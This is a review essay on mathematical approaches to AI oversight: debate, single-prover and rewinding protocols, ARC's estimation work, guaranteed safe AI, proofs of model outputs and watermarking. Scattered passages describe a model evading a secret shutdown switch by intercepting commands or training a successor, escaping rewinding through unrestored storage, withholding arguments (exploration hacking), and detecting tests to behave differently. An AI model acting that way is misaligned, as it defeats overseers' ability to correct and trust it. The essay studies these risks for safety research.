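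They also found that bad verdicts can do disproportionate damage. In ordinary online learning, a learner that receives $k$ false labels makes little more than $k$ extra mistakes in the long run. In some debate problems, a learner that would otherwise make at most $d$ mistakes makes a number proportional to $dk$. For $d = 20$, ten bad verdicts could cause on the order of 200 mistakes. These are constructed worst cases, so they show only that the 2018 hope can fail.

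### Experiments with language models

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In some early studies, debate helped partly because the debaters quoted from a passage that the judge could not see. The benefit is usually smaller when the judge can see everything.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that harder setting. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the same judge heard only the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

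| Task | Debating model | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

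The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. That matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after hearing the critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

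Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, so little of the gain came from the back-and-forth that the theorems depend on. Rebuttals might matter more if the models were trained to debate, which they were not in this experiment.

Humans may be better suited than AI models to judging debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. It accounts for what judges believed beforehand, because a judge who already knew the answer would make debate look effective. Debate improved people's judgments, but its effect on models varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%.

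Neither change is strong evidence by itself. The first would arise by chance about 4% of the time and the second about 7%, and one or two results at the 4% level are unsurprising in 40 experiments. The difference between people and models is still awkward for debate as a training method, because Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would be too expensive and planned to have models predict most of the verdicts.

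Debate may nevertheless be the best available protocol. Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025, and Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. Success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Why useful proofs have to relativize

Debate needs two AIs because the classical methods for checking a single prover don't work with human judgment. Those methods turn yes and no into 1 and 0, and "x and y" into $x \times y$. The verifier then tests the resulting formula at random numbers such as $x = 5$ and $y = 3$. These numbers stand for neither yes nor no, but the formula still has a value there, and a false claim about the formula will probably give the wrong value. A person can judge whether a clause is fair, but can't judge a clause whose letters have been replaced by random numbers.

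A proof relativizes if its guarantee holds whatever oracle the computation may query. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because human judgment acts as an oracle. The 2018 theorem relativizes because its debaters only choose what to say and the judge only answers real questions. Richard Chang and several colleagues proved in 1994 that the corresponding theorem for a single prover fails for a random oracle.

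In its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, AISI asks for impossibility results as well as guarantees, and one such result limits what any single-prover scheme can do. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient relativizing proof covers every oracle computation. For example, suppose a task uses a million human judgments and the output is "yes" only if all of them are "yes". A dishonest prover needs to falsify only one. A verifier who rechecks 1,000 judgments has a 0.1% chance of finding the lie, and would have to recheck most of the million to make detection likely.

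In a debate, the honest opponent would point out the false judgment. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that this assumes that the two AIs are equally capable, that training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. A developer who doubts one model may have little reason to trust another from the same training.

### One prover and a robust task

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the tasks to robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right is not very reliable. Developers could make some tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

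The prover first lists all the questions in the computation, with the answers it claims people would give. It then proves that its output follows from the list, and classical methods work for this step because it no longer involves human judgment. The verifier then picks a few entries at random and puts those questions to real people. If the output is wrong, many of the listed answers must be false, and a small sample will probably include one.

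Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest prover could change its answers partway through. The protocol therefore makes the prover send short checksums of its answers at the start.

Chen and colleagues offer several versions. In those that are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, the verifier's work can still grow with the size of the computation. Another version removes nearly all of that work but uses cryptography, so it depends on a hardness assumption. A further protocol does not require robustness and needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Nobody knows how to convert a person's judgment into that form, although it can be done for a database.

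### Rewinding the prover

Three months later Guan and colleagues found a way to reduce the verifier's work without cryptography. A verifier normally has to stop the prover from changing its claims from one question to the next, and deployed succinct arguments do this with hash functions. But a developer who runs an AI can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The AI then answers each question without knowing about the others, which makes it much harder to lie consistently.

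The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as rewinding erases everything. It fails if the AI can save information in storage that the verifier does not restore.

The last step is the same kind of spot check as before. If a wrong output requires at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers to be false, then $t$ random checks miss all the false answers with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Guan and colleagues wanted this to be below $2^{-41}$, or about one in two trillion. For $\varepsilon = 0.31$, this requires

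$$t \ge \frac{41 \ln 2}{-\ln 0.69} \approx \frac{28.42}{0.371} \approx 76.6$$

so 77 checks are enough. The size of the whole task doesn't appear in the formula, but the cost rises quickly for less robust tasks:

| False answers needed for a wrong output | Checks needed | Human time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 77 | 1.3 hours |
| 10% | 270 | 4.5 hours |
| 1% | 2,828 | 47 hours |
| 0.1% | 28,405 | 473 hours |

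A developer could save time by accepting a larger risk of error. Allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, for example, would cut the number of checks by a factor of about four, from 77 to 19 in the first row.

Guan and colleagues based their test on the 2018 digit experiment. Their oracle was an image classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The task was to show it many random six-pixel views of one image and report whether most of its guesses were a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million).

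The verifier typically needed about 76 queries, regardless of the number of views. It took about an eighth as long as direct calculation on the largest task, but direct calculation was faster for tasks with fewer than about seven million views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct calculation on the largest tasks. That ratio probably overstates the prover's overhead in practice, because the program looked up the classifier's guesses in a table of stored results. If each guess took a person a minute, the prover's extra arithmetic would add relatively little time.

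In a separate test without an oracle, they applied rewinding to Flock, the fast prover for hash functions. The modified prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, and the time for the largest batch fell from 19.8 seconds to 10.6. The prover no longer had to hash its proof. The system could also use a lower security setting because a cheating prover gets only one attempt, whereas with Flock's ordinary proofs it can retry privately until a forgery works.

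Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the digit test bears little resemblance to real oversight. They selected 50 images for which the task was fairly robust, and the views were random, whereas the 2018 debaters chose pixels to mislead the judge. A verifier could also have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about the same number of views. The protocol becomes necessary when a task processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the test did neither. They also treat restoring a model's state as if it took no work, although the verifier restores the prover before every question and must copy its state each time.

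### Self-proving models and the five milestones

For questions with exact answers, developers could train the model to act as the prover. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is correct. A badly trained model will fail to prove some true answers, but however training went, the verifier has only a small probability of accepting a false one. Their example was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Chen and colleagues note that the method is for computations that already have interactive proofs, so it doesn't extend to human judgment.

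None of these schemes is known to have reached real use:

| Scheme | Problem posed | Feasibility proved | First implementation | First real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with perfect players | 2018 | 2018 | 2018, on digits | none |
| Doubly efficient debate | 2018 | 2023 | none known | none |
| Prover-estimator debate | 2020 | 2025, corrected by 2026 | none known | none |
| Self-proving models | 2024 | 2024 | 2024, on arithmetic | none |
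| Single prover, robust tasks | 2026 | 2026 | none | none |
| Rewinding | 2026 | 2026 | 2026, on digits | none |

The language-model experiments are not in the table because they tested simpler forms of debate than the later theorems describe. Eight years after its first theorem, debate is not yet in use. Of the seven cryptographic successes, only public-key encryption was in use that early.

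## Explaining networks, proving safety and marking AI output

Debate and the single-prover protocols test an AI's claims without examining the AI itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, is trying to predict what a network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other researchers want to prove that an AI's actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world, or to prove which network produced an answer. Watermarking only makes AI-written text recognisable, and it came into use within two years.

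### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's programme grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has when nobody can check the report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrated this with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have predicted the theft, but the owner still sees a diamond.

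A developer could train an extra program, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training would reward the reporter for answers that people believe are right. But a reporter that accurately translates the AI's internal state would score no better than one that predicts what a person watching the camera would think. Their answers differ only when the camera image is misleading. If such a case gets into the training data, the person labels it wrongly, and training favours the reporter that predicts the person's belief.

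Researchers have proposed many ways to favour the honest reporter, but nobody has proved that any of them works in general. After five years the problem is still at the first milestone.

ARC's later work approaches the problem indirectly. The camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there. Someone with a precise explanation of this pattern could, in principle, notice when the camera showed a diamond for some other reason. Researchers need to define mathematically what counts as an explanation before they can do the same for a network.

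### Estimates that don't trust samples

Most networks are too irregular for anyone to prove much about their behaviour. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied a kind of reasoning weaker than proof, which mathematicians often use, that treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. They asked whether an algorithm, which they called a heuristic estimator, could combine such arguments into a best guess without accepting spurious ones.

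The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, illustrates the idea with prime factors. Every whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 100 numbers and 60 of them score +1, a pollster would estimate the average at 0.2. A heuristic estimator starts from zero, because there is no reason to expect either score more often, and it does not extrapolate from the checked numbers to the rest. It counts only the surplus of 20 found in the checked numbers, so its estimate is 20 out of $2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002.

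ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, although it admits it has no exact definition of the word. The rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This matters for alignment because an AI that behaves well only during testing would defeat any method that relies on that assumption.

Mechanistic estimates could also detect events too rare to show up in testing. *ARC progress update* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester would need around $10^{18}$ random trials to see it once. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately from about a million trials and multiply the results.

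Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The method may use an explanation of the particular network that is no longer than its list of weights. In an early version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues closed this loophole by requiring the method to do well on a randomly chosen question about the network, since a short explanation cannot store the answers to all such questions.

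### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing such methods. One of the smallest has ten weights. It takes two numbers as input, identifies the smaller one, and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

ARC built a perfect version by hand that shows roughly how the trained one works. Given 3 and then 5, its first internal unit stores 3. When the 5 arrives, that unit becomes 5 − 3 = 2. The second unit computes 3 − 5 = −2, which the network replaces with zero. A positive value in the first unit means that the first number was smaller. The trained network's weights are slightly inaccurate, so it sometimes compares the second number with about 1.0005 times the first.

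ARC estimated the error rate from the weights alone:

1. Draw each pair of numbers as a point on a plane, so that equal numbers lie on a diagonal line. The network applies a different simple formula in each of six wedge-shaped regions.
2. In four of the regions, the relative sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer.
3. The diagonal runs through the other two. There, the line at which the network changes its answer differs from the diagonal by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.
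4. The errors lie in the slivers between the two lines. Each sliver has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, which makes 1/2,048 in total.

The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate is

$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate, and took only a handful of operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials.

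Checking every region is infeasible for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but has failed to fully understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Five of that network's 16 internal units track the largest numbers so far, but most of the others have more complicated connections. ARC's researchers would consider even matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and leading language models have billions of times as many weights.

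### Beating sampling on random networks

Untrained networks are easier in one respect, because their weights are random numbers with no learned structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) that a mechanistic method can outperform sampling on these networks.

A single unit shows how this is possible. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero. Calculus gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.399. Estimating that average with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

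In a full network, the inputs to later layers only approximately follow bell curves. The method therefore tracks the mean, how the units vary together, and a series of corrections called cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. It updates these figures layer by layer without running any inputs through the network.

Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ for a network with $n$ units in each layer and a fixed number of layers. The new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof assumes each unit computes a polynomial, though the experiments used the standard kind of unit.

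For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed about a thousandth as much arithmetic as sampling. With four hidden layers, they needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

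These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often runs slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

ARC then sponsored a public contest with $150,000 in prizes. In the first phase, on networks 32 layers deep, most of the best entries were variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units each, partly to make ARC's approach more competitive. In September, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth, reported in *Everything we tried* a result about 200 times better than sampling on these networks. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under the contestant's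 direction. ARC's method can therefore improve quickly where it works, but it still has difficulty with deep networks, even untrained ones.

Training creates a bigger one, because patterns the method leaves out can become important. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, gives some evidence from trained models. In tests on language models with one to four layers, methods that use the network's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. But these methods had no guarantee like the one for random networks.

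### ARC's missing ingredients

ARC hopes eventually to estimate the probability that a powerful model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The Alignment Research Center overview lists five ingredients, the last of them optional:

| Ingredient | Present state |
|---|---|
| Estimating behaviour from the weights | theorem for wide random networks |
| Finding the structure that training adds, and using it to improve the estimates | no non-trivial case fully understood |
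| Handling real-world inputs | bounded technical questions, mostly not yet attempted |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | very little recent work |
| Detecting good results that arise for the wrong reasons | no well-defined conjecture |

The first is the only one with a feasibility result, and that result doesn't cover trained networks. Only the last would catch the photograph in front of the camera.

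Cryptography is an obstacle to the second ingredient because someone could use program obfuscation to hide a network's structure so well that nobody could feasibly recover it from the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. If keeping this record takes as much computation as the training, the total computation doubles, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

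Another worry is that training may produce behaviour that nobody could explain. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture addresses a simple version of this. A random network will almost certainly give an entirely negative output for some input. If a particular network never does, the conjecture holds that a short, checkable piece of evidence can show that it isn't a typical random network. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson doubts this and suspects that the reason a network never gives such an output would usually be inscrutable. Aaronson and a student, John Dunbar, worked out for which kinds of network the question makes sense, but they didn't settle the conjecture.

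Even a good explanation of a model might omit a hidden plan to misbehave later. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, points out that an explanation has limited room and would naturally concentrate on whatever makes the model perform well in training, and such a plan contributes nothing to that performance. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer answers in 2026, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

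Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He gives less than even odds to the riskiest assumption, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers already prove that some machines are safe without understanding everything inside them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this to AI using three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how actions affect the AI's surroundings, a specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. A weaker proof can instead limit the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

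For example, suppose an AI controls the drain of a 100-litre water tank. The world model states that between 3 and 5 litres flow in every minute and that the open drain removes 8. The specification is that the level must never exceed 90 litres. The AI proposes to check the level once a minute and to open the drain for the next minute whenever it is above 80. The verifier needs to consider only two cases:

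- At 80 litres or less, the drain stays closed and the level rises by at most 5, to no more than 85.
- Between 80 and 85 litres, the drain opens and the level falls by at least 3.

If the level starts at or below 85 litres, it therefore never goes above 85. This holds for every possible future in the model, including ones that no test would have covered. The verifier doesn't have to trust the AI, whether the plan came from a simple rule or an enormous network.

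Now suppose a pipe bursts and 12 litres a minute flow in. The proof is still valid, but the tank gains 4 litres a minute with the drain open and soon overflows. Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that outside mathematics, a proof's model will normally differ from reality in this way. Nobody has an exact model of a human body or a society, and even if someone did, they couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A superhuman AI might also find the action for which the model is most wrong.

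Supporters reply that the model can include a margin for error instead of being exact. An engineer who doubts the inflow figure can allow for 0 to 7 litres, and the proof still works with slightly different numbers. A monitor can compare the world with the model while the system runs, and hand control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. Developers can also begin with machinery that people already model well.

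This seems a good answer for a water tank or a power grid. It is much less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, because nobody knows what range of human reactions would be wide enough to be safe but narrow enough for the proof to permit any useful advice.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models, use AI to help write the models and proofs, and build a "gatekeeper" that lets another AI act only within proven limits. The intended early uses were in areas such as energy and clinical trials.

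By 2026 there was still no public evidence that any developer used such a gatekeeper on a leading model. The nearest successes are much narrower. In 2017, for instance, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. No theorem shows that the general proposal is feasible, since it would have to assume an adequate world model, and that assumption is the part in dispute.

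### Proving which model produced an output

A succinct argument can prove the more limited claim that a particular network produced a particular answer. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, made with a hash function. With each answer, it sends a proof that weights with this fingerprint produce that answer from the customer's question. The proof need not reveal the weights, and the customer can check it without running the model.

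The 1992 results already covered neural networks, because they apply to any computation. Networks are difficult to handle in practice because they are very large and use rounded decimals and functions such as exponentials, while proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field. The first well-known implementation for networks, SafetyNets (2017), used units that square their inputs, which is easy to express as a polynomial. More recent systems handle the functions networks normally use by proving that each result appears in a table of precomputed values.

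In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A 2025 system, zkPyTorch, needed about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on one processor core. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. This is a rough estimate, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and provers have continued to improve.

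Such proofs would help with oversight. An outside evaluator could test a model and publish its fingerprint, and customers could then use the proofs to confirm that the company hadn't substituted an untested model. But a proof shows only that the network's output was computed correctly. If the network has learned to deceive people, its deceptive answers will have valid proofs too.

### Watermarking

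In 2022, during a two-year leave at OpenAI, Aaronson found a way to mark a language model's text without making it worse. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone but picks the token using numbers that look random and are computed from a secret key and the preceding words.

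Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 75% and "big" 25%. The key produces a number between 0 and 1 for each word, say 0.60 for "large" and 0.90 for "big". The scheme raises each number to the power of one divided by the word's probability and picks the word with the highest result:

| Word | Probability | Secret number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.75 | 0.60 | $0.60^{4/3} = 0.51$ |
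| big | 0.25 | 0.90 | $0.90^{4} = 0.66$ |

Here "big" wins. It wins whenever the number for "large" is below the cube of the number for "big". The average cube of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/4, so "big" still appears a quarter of the time. Readers see each word as often as before, but the chosen words tend to have high secret numbers.

Anyone with the key can recompute those numbers. If $r$ is the number for a chosen word, the detector adds $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ to a running total. Each word adds 1 on average in unwatermarked text, and 1.5 in watermarked text if the model was choosing between two equally likely words each time. After 100 such choices, unwatermarked text scores 100, give or take 10, and watermarked text scores about 150. When only one continuation is plausible, as in a famous quotation, the scheme cannot affect the choice of word, so it leaves no mark.

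In this scheme, the same preceding words always give the same numbers, so someone who repeatedly asks similar questions might notice the repetition. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir fixed this flaw. In their method, the model first writes ordinary text until it has made enough unpredictable choices, and the scheme then uses that text to generate the numbers that follow. Two answers almost never start with the same text. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, nobody without the key can efficiently detect the watermark, however many questions they ask.

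Neither scheme's watermark is hard to remove. Aaronson notes that a student can ask for an essay in French and put it through a translation program. Researchers don't yet know whether a watermark could survive in the ideas of a text, or what that would mean.

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't mark its text. In 2024 Google added a very similar scheme, SynthID, to the text its Gemini models produce, after finding in a test on nearly 20 million answers that users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. SynthID draws several candidate words from the model and chooses one through a knockout tournament, using secret numbers to decide each match.

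| Line of work | Posed | Proved feasible | First implementation | First real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2021 | no | none | none |
| Estimating behaviour from weights | 2022 | 2026, for random networks | 2025, for random networks | none |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 2024 | no general result | narrow systems only | none known |
| Proofs of model outputs | by 2017 | 1992, for any computation | 2017 | none known on leading models |
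| Watermarking | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 |

Watermarking had a deployment lag of two years, shorter than any of the seven cryptographic successes. The scheme was practical from the start because it adds only a little arithmetic to a step the model already performs. A company that runs a model can switch it on without retraining the model or asking users to change anything. The goal was also easy to define, since a detector either identifies text from the company's model or doesn't. But Google has given few people access to its detector, so it is of limited use to teachers and others who want to check a text.

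Watermarking marks harmful and helpful answers alike, so it doesn't meet the standard for a deployable alignment tool. Related cryptography might influence behaviour more directly. Aaronson discusses training a model to shut down when it receives a secret phrase, and hiding the phrase so well in the weights that even the model couldn't find it. But a model might get around this off switch without finding it, by running inside a program that intercepts any shutdown command or by training a successor that lacks the switch. Researchers don't yet have a formal definition of a switch that a model could remove only by damaging its own abilities.

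## Where the comparison with cryptography holds and where it fails

Anyone who expects alignment theory to repeat cryptography's successes relies on six premises:

1. Researchers can define exactly what an alignment scheme has to achieve, as cryptographers did for secrecy.
2. The schemes already work in principle and lack only speed.
3. Developers can build the AI systems that the theorems describe.
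4. The people who act as judges are reliable enough.
5. Alignment schemes will get the public attacks and the paying users that ciphers had.
6. No mathematical limit rules out an affordable version.

If all six premises held, a reasonable first guess would be that a scheme whose theorem is already proved needs about 20 years to become usable. The premises about definitions and mathematical limits hold up fairly well, but those about speed, training and human judges are much weaker.

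### Defining success

Theorems about interactive proofs assume that the verifier has a precise mathematical statement to check. Aaronson asks how anyone could write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and suspects that writing it is about 90% of the problem.

Secrecy was also hard to define. Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, record that Claude Shannon wrote a theory of secrecy in a classified memo in 1945 and published it in 1949. Shannon proved that nobody can break the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key as long as the message. By Shannon's standard, an encrypted message must reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. No public-key scheme can meet that standard, because such an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. Cryptographers had no weaker definition that suited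 public-key encryption until Goldwasser and Micali presented one in 1982, about two years after the first organisations began using such encryption. (Shoup's date of 1984 is that of the journal version.)

The lack of a definition today is therefore poor evidence that nobody will find one. But engineers who used RSA before the definition existed could fix their systems afterwards, while the developers of a very powerful AI might not get a second attempt.

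Oracles offer a way to proceed without defining good intentions. The theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 covers any problem whose solutions people could verify by extremely long reflection. Success can then be defined exactly, as the protocol accepting an answer only if people would have accepted it after the full reflection, which is too long to carry out. Whether people would judge correctly after that reflection is a separate question that the mathematics doesn't address.

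This definition still requires a procedure that people could follow if they had the time. Yael Kalai, who helped design the interactive proofs for "muggles" and the single-prover protocol for robust tasks, thinks AI differs from cloud computing in this respect. A cloud customer has a program and lacks only the computing power to run it, so a succinct argument can certify that the program gives a particular output. Someone who asks an AI which medical treatment to try has no such program. *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai* (Woods, 2025) quotes her as saying that with AI, "I don't know how the AI should compute it."

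The new single-prover protocols cover tasks between these two extremes, where people could write down the procedure but not carry it out in full. Chen and colleagues list the harder case, in which the verifier has no description of the computation, as an open problem. The first premise fails for now in that harder case, which may include much of what people will want from a superhuman AI.

### Missing speed and missing assumptions

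The early PCP constructions were too slow to be practical, but they would have worked for anyone with a fast enough computer. We can distinguish between alignment schemes in a similar way, by asking what each would still lack if the honest participants had unlimited computing power.

| Scheme | What costs too much, or may do | What a faster computer would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of model outputs | proving each answer | nothing, for the narrow claim they prove |
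| Doubly efficient debate | writing out the whole argument | well-trained debaters and reliable judges |
| Prover-estimator debate | the estimator's work and the number of debates | stable arguments, well-trained debaters and reliable judges |
| Single prover, robust tasks | not yet measured | robust tasks and reliable judges |
| Rewinding | the prover's work | robust tasks, reliable judges and complete erasure of the AI's memory |
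| Estimating behaviour from weights | deep networks | a way to find and use the structure that training adds |
| Guaranteed safe AI | writing the models and proofs | an adequate model of the world |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | unknown | a method that works in principle |

Only proofs of model outputs clearly fit the cryptographic pattern, and they establish only that a particular network produced an answer. How long cryptography's successful methods took to be deployed is weak evidence of how long the other gaps will take to close, because those methods did not have to close such gaps.

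Debate shows that theorists can make a method more efficient without weakening its assumptions. Between 2018 and 2023, they reduced the honest debater's work from exponential to polynomial. That improvement was as large as most in cryptography and came faster, but the theorems still assumed that human judgments provide the right standard.

Cryptography, like AI alignment, relies on unproved assumptions. Several of cryptography's failed in 2026, and according to AI Frontiers, AI has a real chance of proving that every public-key method is breakable. But cryptographers assume that fixed mathematical problems are hard. Factoring is the same problem now as in 1977, so every failed attack since then gives today's users some reassurance. The assumption that a network has no hidden plan applies only to that network, so the developer has to justify it again for the next model.

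The nearest cryptographic parallel is program obfuscation. Researchers took seven years to get from a candidate construction based on doubtful assumptions to one based on well-studied assumptions, and obfuscation still has no general use. This precedent is discouraging, though a single case can't support a forecast.

### What training would have to produce

Programmers write the code for the honest participants in a cryptographic protocol, but in debate, training has to produce an honest debater. The guarantee of doubly efficient debate holds however cleverly a dishonest debater argues, but only if the opponent follows the honest strategy.

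A single-prover proof depends less on training than debate does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the soundness of self-proving models must hold against every prover, including a badly trained one. In debate, a badly trained model can fail to answer its opponent's lie.

Many of the theorems describe an equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), for example, studies a game in which one model translates another's solution into a form that a weaker model can check. It proves that the translation is faithful and the checks are sound at equilibrium, but this does not imply that training will reach that equilibrium.

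Strong play can be far from equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite AlphaZero as a model for training debaters. AlphaZero became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. KataGo, another superhuman Go program, was also trained largely by self-play, but in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to beat KataGo.

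A model might also avoid equilibrium deliberately. Suppose a debater knows an argument that would expose a certain kind of lie but never uses it. Training can reinforce only the arguments the model tries, so this one never becomes more likely, and training may look finished. Researchers call this exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

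One of several tests the sketch suggests is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't withholding many arguments. Researchers found KataGo's weakness in a similar way. However, Bob could be withholding arguments too, especially if he began as a copy of the same model.

This line of work has an advantage over trying to detect scheming, which nobody has defined exactly. The reward a model gives up is at least a number, much as cryptographers replaced a general idea of secrecy with an attacker's chance of winning a game. The sketch also limits the damage from remaining errors, because its hypothetical AI researcher works for perhaps 12 hours in an isolated data centre, which the developer then resets. Even for this setting, the sketch concludes that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety.

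A model may also behave differently after release than it did in testing. Aaronson notes that any model from a reputable company will have given reassuring answers in testing, whether those answers were sincere or the model had detected the test. Theorists can prove very little about how a trained model will act on inputs unlike those it has seen.

Cryptography also has a gap between ideal and built systems. In many deployed succinct arguments, the prover hashes its own commitment and uses the result in place of a random question from a live verifier. This shortcut is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Its security proofs usually assume that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real function is.

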